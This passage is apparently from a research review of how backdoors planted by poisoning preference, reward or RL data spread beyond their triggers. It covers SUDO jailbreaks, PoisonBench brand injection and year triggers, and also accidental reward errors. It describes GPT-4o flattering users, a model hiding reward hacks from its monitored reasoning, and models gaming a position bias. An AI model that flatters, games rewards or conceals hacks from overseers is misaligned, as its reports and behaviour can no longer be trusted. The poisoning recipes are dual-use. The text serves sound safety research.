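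One disagreement remains, about the same footnote's statement that the attack works with benign fine-tuning data. The paper gives no figures for that case. The evidence for the opposing claim, that reward poisoning fails on its own, is also limited. It consists only of a grid of compliance rates for one model and score plots for Llama-3 8B. The grid's caption names Qwen3 1.7B, but this is probably a mistake, because the combined attack succeeds in the grid and Sanderson and colleagues describe Qwen3 1.7B as resistant to it.

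Both claims may still be right, because the starting policies were so different. PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy generates one. At a rate of 5%, a single pass over the data includes about 2,130 triggered prompts. With one answer per prompt, a policy that complies once in 10,000 attempts will probably never receive the reward for complying, while one that complies once in a hundred will receive it about 21 times, so PPO can reinforce compliance.

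The policy in the 2026 experiments had just learned from 4,500 explicit refusals, so it seldom complied with anything harmful. In the "SUDO" experiments, the policy had learned only from the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and was much less harmless than it became after PPO. It had probably also learned some tendency to comply after "SUDO", even though fine-tuning alone did not produce a general backdoor.

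An older and much smaller experiment, *BadGPT* (2023), fits this explanation. It poisoned 10% of the data for a reward model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, with "cf" as the trigger. It then trained GPT-2 with that reward model. The attack succeeded on 98.37% of triggered prompts and left accuracy on clean data about the same. GPT-2 can write both favourable and unfavourable text without special training, so it readily produced the answers that the poisoned reward model scored highly.

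Other differences could matter too. Sanderson and colleagues used a fairly strong KL penalty of 0.3 and trained only a small set of added weights during PPO. They counted answers that complied with the request, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked at scores from a clean reward model, which can fall even when the model doesn't fully comply. Exploration can't explain everything, because Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack despite the poison in its fine-tuning data.

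A similar difference probably explains the conflicting results on supervised fine-tuning, where ninety examples were enough in 2026 but thousands of "SUDO" examples had failed earlier. The ninety examples contained explicit harmful answers. The "SUDO" examples contained answers that annotators had rejected in HH-RLHF, many of which are only slightly worse than the preferred answers. For one question about ambushing a politician, the preferred answer claims not to know and the rejected one says that the question is serious, so swapping them teaches a model nothing about compliance.

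The threshold also depends on the algorithm. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) obtained harmful answers from DPO-trained models by poisoning 0.5% of the same data, but only when they chose the most influential pairs.

### A backdoor with a proper clean baseline

Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO because, in the form they consider, its rewards come from automatic checks, so an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. *Backdoors in RLVR* shows that poisoned training prompts can plant a backdoor even in that setting. It also reports safety scores without the trigger for policies trained on clean and on poisoned data, which most of the jailbreak experiments lack.

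The study covers five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks (mathematics, science and programming), with 200 poisoned examples added each time. Compared with training on clean data, the poison raised the rate of harmful answers to triggered prompts by 41 to 65 percentage points, with an average of 54. Safety scores on prompts without the trigger fell by 0.2 points on average. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but any spillover of harm was evidently tiny.

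The difference may not have been exactly zero. The poisoned policy had the lower safety score in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and the higher score in the other. This is weak evidence at most, because there are no error bars and every task used the same five models.

Ordinary training reduced Llama-3 8B's safety score more than the poison did. The score fell from 27.6 to 22.6 after clean training on mathematics, and to 22.1 after poisoned training. Comparing the poisoned model only with the starting model would make the attack seem responsible for the whole 5.5-point loss, but clean training alone produced a loss of 5.0 points.

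### What kept harmful compliance behind the trigger

In all of these experiments, the attacker added the trigger to the prompt, and the trigger almost never occurred in the clean data. "SUDO" and the contest strings are conspicuous. "I need an honest answer, no games" is ordinary English, but the exact sentence is rare, so a model can still distinguish triggered prompts from the rest. The triggers that leaked badly into untriggered prompts, "How" and "can you", are common phrases.

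Clean harmlessness training also penalises the target behaviour. The clean pairs in the harmlessness data concern harm directly, whereas those in the brand experiment gave the reward model no evidence about mentions of Pfizer. Even at a poisoning rate of 5%, the other 95% of the harmlessness data teaches the reward model to score harmful answers lower when the trigger is absent. During PPO, a policy that began to comply with ordinary harmful requests would therefore lose reward. Responses to those prompts did change from "Sorry, what?" to "...", but a harmlessness reward would do little to prevent that change.

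However, a jailbreak may stay conditional on its trigger even when the clean reward does not penalise harmful compliance. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the automatic checks reward correct solutions and do not measure harm, yet the models complied with harmful requests almost only when the trigger was present. These models had already learned to refuse before the attack began, and the clean training tasks did not reward them for abandoning refusal.

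## Twenty-two models tested without the trigger

Most of the jailbreak experiments covered only a few models and gave few numbers for prompts without the trigger. Fu, Sharma and colleagues designed *PoisonBench* to score models on prompts with and without the trigger. They poisoned 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. When the trigger was absent, a few of the poisoned models changed a great deal, but most hardly changed, which is strong evidence that spillover is not inevitable.

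### Two attacks and two scores

The first attack, content injection, makes a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Fu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite winning answers from HH-RLHF to include the target, and pairs with rewritten answers made up 3% of the data. The second attack, alignment deterioration, makes answers worse in one respect. For this attack, they used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They swapped the winner and loser in 5% of the pairs, choosing pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed on the targeted quality.

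In both attacks the trigger was "What do you think?", added to the end of the prompt. The models went through clean supervised fine-tuning and then one pass of DPO on the poisoned pairs.

For content injection, let $f$ be the share of answers that name the target. The two scores are

$$\text{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \lvert f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}} \rvert$$

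Attack success (AS) is how much more often the poisoned model names the target on triggered prompts than the clean model does. The stealth score (SS) starts at 1 and loses the size of the change on prompts without the trigger. For alignment deterioration, an open reward model called ArmoRM rates the targeted quality, and $r$ is the average rating:

$$\text{AS} = r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \lvert r_{\text{no trigger}} - r_{\text{clean}} \rvert$$

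The published figures are multiplied by 100, so a stealth score of 98 means a deviation of two points. Dividing that deviation by the attack success gives the size of the spillover ratio. This calculation assumes that a clean model behaves the same with or without "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. The assumption is safe for mentions of Tesla but less so for helpfulness.

The stealth score uses an absolute difference, so a model that became less helpful on ordinary prompts gets the same score as one that became more helpful by the same amount. The score also measures only the targeted behaviour. The rewritten answers averaged 66 to 68 words and the losing answers 50 or 51, so the poisoned pairs rewarded length as well as mentions. If training made the models write longer answers on ordinary prompts, the stealth score would not show it.

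Fu and colleagues looked for side effects only on triggered prompts. On those prompts, for example, the clean version of Qwen-1.5-14b beat HH-RLHF's preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time, while the version that promoted Trump did so 26% of the time.

A high stealth score can also mean that the attack was weak. If an attack adds mentions to 5% of answers whether or not the trigger is present, the trigger has no effect, but the stealth score is still 95.

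### Strong backdoors leaked least

In the content injection tests, 19 of the 22 models deviated by less than two points on average across the four targets. The exceptions were Llama-2-7b (2.1 points), Phi-2 (2.7) and Llama-2-13b (7.2). On UltraFeedback, every model's average deviation was below 1.5 points.

For content injection, we can work out the direction of most of these changes. Fu and colleagues published counts for 21 of the clean models, and none of those models named any target in more than 38 of 8,552 test answers, or 0.44%. Any change larger than 0.44 percentage points must be an increase, because the share can't fall below zero.

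The 22 models and four targets make 88 combinations. Grouping them by how well the attack worked shows a clear pattern:

| Rise in mentions with the trigger | Combinations | Median deviation without it | Median ratio | Ratio above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 points | 40 | 0.9 points | 0.38 | 16 |
| 10 to 50 points | 25 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 50 points or more | 23 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0 |

Stronger backdoors did not come with more spillover. Among the 23 strongest, the highest ratio of the increase without the trigger to the increase with it was 0.05. This was for Llama-2-7b and immigration, where mentions rose by 3.67 points without the trigger and 72.38 points with it.

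Small denominators make the ratios in the first row unstable. Yi-1.5-9b's ratio of 1.1 for immigration comes from changes of 0.08 and 0.07 points, each a handful of answers. In the UltraFeedback tests, Yi-1.5-6b deviated by 3.22 points on honesty, while the triggered effect was 0.19 points, so the ratio of 17 is meaningless.

Still, chance in the choice of test prompts can't account for all the high ratios. Phi-2 mentioned immigration 8.75 points more often with the trigger and 6.95 points more often without it, which is nearly 600 extra answers on ordinary prompts. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues poisoned supervised fine-tuning instead of the preference data, and Phi-2's mentions of immigration rose by 95.19 points with the trigger while the deviation without it fell to 0.55. Models that barely learn a behaviour may also barely learn when to show it. The clean answers in the fine-tuning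 data may also have helped Phi-2 limit the behaviour to prompts with the trigger.

### What kept the mentions conditional

In *Best-of-Venom*, which used no trigger, favourable mentions spread to nearly every answer. In *PoisonBench*, the model had little direct evidence against mentioning Tesla on ordinary prompts, because the clean training pairs hardly ever penalised it. Of those 160,800 pairs, only 56 winning answers and 53 losing ones mentioned Tesla.

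Two differences in training probably helped. The *PoisonBench* models started from clean fine-tuning, unlike the *Best-of-Venom* policies, and DPO has no best-of-N rounds to multiply the mentions.

The clean data may also have helped simply by containing many prompts without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that such examples mattered in a small image classifier. They marked the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them 7. When the fine-tuning data had no clean examples of those digits, the classifier also read 83.5% of the unmarked ones as 7. Adding clean examples removed the error on unmarked digits, but the classifier still misread marked ones.

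They found a similar effect in a language model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. After 1,500 such examples with no trigger and no clean data, 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. In another version, 6,000 examples carried a made-up tag and 30,000 ordinary examples did not. The rate was then 39% to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it, below the original model's 4.8%.

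Both experiments used supervised training. A clean DPO pair only shows which of two answers is better, so the contrast should be weaker there.

Backdoors planted at other stages can be confined to triggered prompts just as well. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with a backdoor from pretraining later went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. On prompts without the trigger, they produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples. That output was a specific payload, though, which may be easier to confine to triggered prompts than a matter of degree such as length.

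### The case of Llama-2-13b

Llama-2-13b is the clearest exception:

| Target | Rise with the trigger | Deviation without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | 25.22 points | 16.24 points | 0.64 |
| Tesla | 11.06 | 8.88 | 0.80 |
| Immigration | 9.53 | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| Trump | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The clean version of this model mentioned Starbucks in three of its 8,552 answers and Tesla in four. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned versions mentioned Starbucks in roughly 1,390 answers, or one in six, and Tesla in roughly 760. A user could notice Starbucks coming up that often without knowing the trigger.

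Fu and colleagues don't discuss this model's leak, and the cause is hard to narrow down. The trigger and data alone can't explain it, because Llama-2-7b had the same ones and mentioned Starbucks 94.94 points more often with the trigger and only 0.37 points more often without it. A single unlucky training run is also doubtful, since three of the four targets leaked by more than two points. Size alone doesn't explain it either, as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models had some of the cleanest backdoors in the benchmark. Something else about this model, or how well the shared training settings suited it, seems more likely.

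The model may also have learned a broader trigger than the one intended. Some ordinary prompts ask for an opinion using different wording, and if the Starbucks answers came mostly from those prompts, the behaviour would still be conditional. The published totals don't separate the prompts by type.

### Helpfulness under five algorithms

The other large deviations come from a comparison of training algorithms. Fu and colleagues used Llama-2-7b and HH-RLHF to attack helpfulness and harmlessness with DPO and four relatives of it:

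| Algorithm | Helpfulness: effect with the trigger | Helpfulness: deviation without it | Ratio | Harmlessness: deviation without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 points | 12.32 points | 0.33 | 0.69 points |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 8.93 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 9.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 8.54 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 21.36 | 0.72 | 1.86 |

Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient because its triggered effect was the smallest, but it also had by far the largest deviation on ordinary prompts. A developer who chose it for its resilience might get a model that had changed almost as much without the trigger as with it.

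IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing answers (measured against the starting model), while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack partly because it overfits less. If so, overfitting less might also make IPO worse at treating a small set of triggered pairs as a special case, which would explain both of its helpfulness figures. This explanation is a guess that they don't test.

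Without the direction of the change, we can't tell how much IPO's backdoor depended on the trigger. If helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell by 21.36 points, adding the trigger lowered it by only another 8.17. If it rose by 21.36, adding the trigger lowered it by 50.89, and IPO's backdoor depended on the trigger more than any of the other four. A fall is more plausible because the attack rewards unhelpful answers, but the paper does not give the averages needed to confirm it.

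The choice of algorithm probably isn't the main cause of the leak. Without the trigger, the models trained with each of the five algorithms deviated by at least 8.5 points on helpfulness and by less than two on harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the same model's helpfulness by 39.18 points with the trigger, slightly more than on HH-RLHF, but the deviation without the trigger was only 0.20 points.

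One possible explanation is that the clean pairs in the two datasets favour different kinds of answers. UltraFeedback's winning answers had the highest overall scores, which included helpfulness, so its clean data consistently favoured helpful answers. HH-RLHF mixes pairs about helpfulness with pairs about harmlessness, where a refusal often wins, so its clean data would do less to prevent a general loss of helpfulness. In the jailbreak experiments, the clean harmlessness pairs may have confined harmful compliance to triggered prompts in a similar way.

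### Odd phrases and ordinary words

Fu and colleagues also tested eight triggers meant to make Llama-3-8b and Qwen-1.5-14b mention Tesla. Phrases unrelated to the conversation worked best, raising mentions by 85 to 100 points with deviations of at most 0.15. Everyday words, punctuation and the default "What do you think?" raised mentions by 2 to 88 points, with deviations of up to 1.36. The largest deviation came from "please" in Qwen-1.5-14b, where it was 40% of the 3.41 points the trigger added. Some test prompts without an added trigger presumably contained "please" already, which could explain part of that deviation.

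This agrees with the contrast between "SUDO" and common phrases such as "How" and "can you". But an ordinary trigger doesn't have to affect other prompts much. "What do you think?" is about as ordinary as "How", and in most of the 22 models the effect was largely confined to prompts containing it. One difference between the experiments is that Fu and colleagues added their trigger to the end of existing prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' "How" was already part of the question.

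They also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5%. The logarithm of the triggered mention rate rose roughly linearly with the poisoning rate. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied mentions by about four. They don't report untriggered rates for these runs, so it isn't known whether more poison makes the backdoor more or less likely to affect prompts without the trigger.

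### A condition that widens

A model can respond to prompts the attacker never poisoned and still have a working condition. Fu and colleagues showed this with triggers that have a natural order. Every training prompt included a line giving the current year. In clean pairs the year was 2022 or 2023, and in poisoned pairs it was 2024 or 2025. They then tested years from 2020 to 2027. These are the helpfulness ratings:

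| Year in the prompt | Pairs with this year in training | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 62.96 | 62.72 |
| 2021 | none | 62.99 | 62.66 |
| 2022 | clean | 62.98 | 62.93 |
| 2023 | clean | 63.18 | 63.12 |
| 2024 | poisoned | 27.46 | 18.82 |
| 2025 | poisoned | 27.20 | 17.93 |
| 2026 | none | 28.22 | 18.69 |
| 2027 | none | 32.08 | 18.65 |

Both models had evidently learned something like "2024 or later". Llama-3-8b's truthfulness was about 71 for years before 2024 and 62.47 for 2024, and it fell further for later years not used in training, reaching 52.47 for 2027. Version numbers gave a similar result. Clean pairs used 0.8 or 0.9 and poisoned pairs used 1.1 or 1.2, and helpfulness also dropped at 1.3 and 1.4 but not at 0.6 and 0.7.

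Whether this counts as spillover depends on which prompts count as untriggered. Measured from the clean Llama-3-8b's helpfulness rating of 63.71, the spillover ratio is 0.92 with the 2026 and 2027 prompts as the untriggered set, and 0.02 with the 2020 and 2021 prompts. An unconditional change would give a high ratio for both. The model's behaviour depended on the date as sharply as before, but the range of dates that triggered it was wider than the range the attacker had poisoned.

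The distinction also applies to the "How" experiment. Some of the extra length on questions without "How" may have come from questions that mean the same as a "How" question, such as those beginning "What should I do to". The average can't distinguish this from every answer getting longer.

Paraphrases of a trigger usually work less well than the original. With "What do you think?" as the trigger, Llama-3-8b's helpfulness fell by 47.96 points. "What are your thoughts?" lowered it by 19.21 and "How do you see it?" by 2.39. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the trigger "James Bond" also responded to "Jim Bond", though less often.

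How far a condition widens can depend on the model as well as the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in small models that classify prompts as malicious or harmless. The trigger cited one internet standard by number, in a phrase starting with "per". A Qwen model let through 96% of malicious prompts when they cited any standard from the same series, but only 17% when a citation of the same form named a different series. A Llama model responded to the first word instead. It let through about 90% of malicious prompts with any opening starting with "per", and 5% with other openings. The poisoned examples fitted both rules equally well, and the attack did not determine which one a model learned.

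### A preference that rarely reached the answers

The models with weak results in *PoisonBench* may have failed to learn the attacker's preference, or they may have learned it without acting on it. An appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes the second outcome in DPO runs that favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI, where the trigger was the topic of AI.

| Model | Prefers the poisoned answer in training pairs | Negative about AI on new prompts about AI |
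|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

The first column of figures is the share of poisoned pairs in which the model gave the negative answer a higher probability than its rival, before and after DPO. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains the model on how probable one answer is relative to the other. The negative answer can overtake its rival while both become less probable, and then the model is unlikely to write either. In their main experiments, which trained models directly on target answers, backdoors on other tasks succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.

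Memorisation could also explain part of it, because the preference was checked only on pairs the models had just trained on. If the models had only learned those answers, the preference would be as weak on new pairs as it is in new answers. Measuring the preference on held-out pairs would distinguish the two explanations.

The appendix doesn't report how often the models made negative remarks about AI on prompts about other subjects, so we can't compute a spillover ratio. The models did change in other ways. On a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B's win score rose from 58.2 to 76.5 after the poisoned DPO. Most of that gain may be the ordinary effect of preference training, but Wu and colleagues compared the model only with its pre-DPO version, not with one trained on clean pairs.

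## Accidental reward errors at OpenAI and Google

Developers can also get a reward wrong by accident, and OpenAI and Google have both published accounts of training in which part of the reward changed a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. One of OpenAI's two cases closely resembles a leaking backdoor, because the faulty reward applied only under one optional setting, yet the habit it encouraged also appeared without that setting. The companies investigated their own models and chose which figures to publish, so the evidence is more limited than in the attack papers. But both of OpenAI's cases come from products that hundreds of millions of people were using.

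### Goblins outside the "Nerdy" setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of the models behind ChatGPT, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

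The habit was more noticeable in GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT offered several optional personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's message) asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Training may not explain the whole gap, since the prompt itself asked for playful language and the people who chose Nerdy may have asked about different things.

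OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers with either word higher.

This comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or the playful answers they tended to appear in. Hahm and colleagues separated the two in their keyword experiment by scoring pairs of nearly identical answers, but OpenAI describes no such test. By Shapira and colleagues' theorem, either kind of reward would make the creatures more common, but the distinction could matter for the repair. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, filtering out the word "goblin" would not remove the pressure towards other playful words.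 OpenAI did find other such tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

### How far the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit had transferred, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

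The spillover ratio compares rises in percentage points, so it can be low even when training multiplies the rates with and without the prompt by the same factor. Suppose the rate was 78 times higher with the prompt than without it, as it was for "goblin" in ChatGPT, and training doubled both rates. The rise in percentage points would also be 78 times larger with the prompt, giving a spillover ratio of 1/78, or about 0.01. That is similar to the ratios for the cleaner backdoors in *PoisonBench*.

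For a rare word, the relative measure is probably the better guide to what the model learned. In theory, as with the exclamation marks, a fixed bonus multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a set factor, and for a rare word the odds are almost equal to the rate. So if mentions of goblins rose by the same factor on prompts where no bonus applied, the model changed roughly as it would have if OpenAI had applied the reward everywhere. The percentage-point measure is the better guide to what users would notice. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates in training, so the 0.01 is only an illustration.

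The goblins also complicate the pattern from the jailbreak experiments, where the trained behaviour mostly stayed confined to conspicuous triggers such as "SUDO" but spread to other prompts when the trigger was an everyday phrase such as "How". The Nerdy prompt was long and peculiar, so a model should have had no trouble telling whether it was there, but this was evidently not enough to confine the goblins to it. Harmlessness training penalises harmful compliance when "SUDO" is absent, whereas the rest of OpenAI's reward probably did little to discourage an occasional goblin. The word was also already in the model's ordinary vocabulary, so training could make it more frequent.

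### The route through the training data

OpenAI's explanation has two parts. First, a habit rewarded in one setting during training can carry over to others. Second, a feedback loop strengthens the habit. Playful answers earn more reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model starts to mention goblins more often in training. Developers then reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word even more likely. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

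The best-of-N rounds in *Best-of-Venom* formed a similar loop, but in OpenAI's case, reusing the model's answers for fine-tuning could also have removed the Nerdy prompt from the data. If an answer written under that prompt is included without it, training on the answer teaches the model to mention goblins in reply to an ordinary question. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

The loop is a natural explanation for how the habit could pass from one model to the next. The habit increased again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality. However, GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the model may have been trained with the faulty reward as well as on the contaminated data, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

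OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This was similar to removing a backdoor's trigger, because it stopped the most concentrated output without changing the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the goblins to the model's Codex prompt. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

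Only an otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward could show how many of the goblins on ordinary prompts came from that reward, and none of the figures come from such a run. The 175% rise is between ChatGPT before and after a launch, and the two models surely differed in many other ways. The parallel growth with and without the prompt is better evidence, but a second influence on all prompts, such as another reward that slightly favoured whimsical answers, would also raise both rates together. Kim and Choi found that this kind of shared change can be larger than the effect under study. The audit makes a second influence less likely, because the Nerdy reward stood out so clearly.

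### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The episode shows a broad change in ordinary conversations that OpenAI recognised only after launch. It can't show a behaviour spreading beyond its intended condition, because the new reward was not restricted to a particular setting or kind of prompt.

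OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

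A small change in weights can reverse what a combined reward encourages. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by one point on the primary signal and raises it by three points on the user-feedback signal. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by $-0.8 + 0.6 = -0.2$, and the model learns to avoid it. Shifting the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 makes the change $-0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2$, so the model learns to flatter, even though both signals score every answer as they did before. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI doesn't publish its weights, but they show how several adjustments that each seem harmless could together reverse what the model learns.

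Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But OpenAI's usual metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. The A/B test was therefore poorly suited to detecting this fault, because a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on those ratings whether it gives good advice or merely agrees with people.

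None of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed those impressions against good evaluations and satisfied users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

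The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of exposure was considerable.

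OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and that hands-on testing would count for more. Before the episode, it had treated such problems less formally than the safety risks it was already tracking.

The cause is less certain than the timeline. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that each of the changes may have played a part. Its posts don't include the rate of sycophancy before or after the update, or results for a model trained with every change except the thumbs ratings. Those ratings are a plausible main cause, but memory could have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces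 a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't include that kind of breakdown.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Models often mention such hacks in their reasoning, which makes it useful to developers. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there.

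*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the error did not affect Gemini 4 Argon itself. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

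The number of hacks that the model discussed openly seems to have fallen by much less than 61%. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, of which 11 were silent and 89 open. If hacking rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The model may have kept mentioning many of its hacks, but in fewer or less obvious words. The signs of hacking in the solutions may also not match the number of hacks one for one. In either case, a developer who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though hacking probably increased.

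A model can avoid such a penalty by hacking less or by writing less about its hacks. Hacking less gives up whatever reward the hacks were earning, while writing less about them may lose no reward. The penalty didn't depend on any feature of the prompt, so a spillover ratio wouldn't make sense here. As in the attacks, though, training changed something other than its intended target. Google meant the penalty to discourage shortcuts, but in this run it mostly changed how openly the model took them.

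Unlike OpenAI, Google has a rough control. In a comparable run after Google removed "thought visibility", which presumably means that the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's statements about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run, and that seems right. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise in signs of hacking. Models can get better at exploiting a grader as training continues, so hacking might have increased just as much without the penalty. The two runs also may not have used the same starting weights and prompts. A jump from 11.2% to 36.4% is probably too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but we can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be when training a production model.

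## Misleading rewards in two laboratory experiments

OpenAI published no results from an identical model trained without the faulty reward. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained such controls for a small, artificial exploit, choosing option A on every multiple-choice question. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more alarming exploit, in which a chatbot earned good ratings by encouraging some users' addictions or violence. Neither experiment involved an attacker. The model trained to choose option A also did so on subjects absent from its training, while the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour mostly in the users who rewarded it.

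### Always option A

Mishra and colleagues turned GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, into multiple-choice questions with four options. They shuffled the position of the right answer in the unbiased condition and always put it at A in the biased one. The 1,266 training questions were otherwise the same. The biased data contained no wrong labels, so checking them one by one would not reveal the bias. But a model trained on that data could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A without reading it.

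The researchers used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and up to three random seeds per model. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format of the answer, not on the reasoning. They then tested the models on 135 new maths questions with the right answers in random positions.

The shortcut took over in many of the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B chose A on 26% of test questions after unbiased training and 94% after biased training, and its accuracy was 82% and 31% respectively. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most susceptible model overall:

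| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unbiased training | Biased training | Biased, then recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths | 67% | 26% | – |
| Chooses A on maths | 33% | 99% | – |
| Right number in the reasoning, wrong option chosen | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Chooses A on other subjects | 27% | 77% | about 84% in two runs |
| Chooses the harmful career when it is option A | 4% | 84% | 70% |
| Chooses the harmful career when it is option B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

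The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy under the same biased reward. GRPO may explain part of this, because if a model solves a problem every time, all its answers earn the same reward and the shortcut earns nothing extra. The order of training may also have mattered. In the first stage the models answered with only a letter and no written reasoning, and a small model that has to guess can gain a lot by always guessing A. Ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-3.1-8B was good at these problems and still collapsed.

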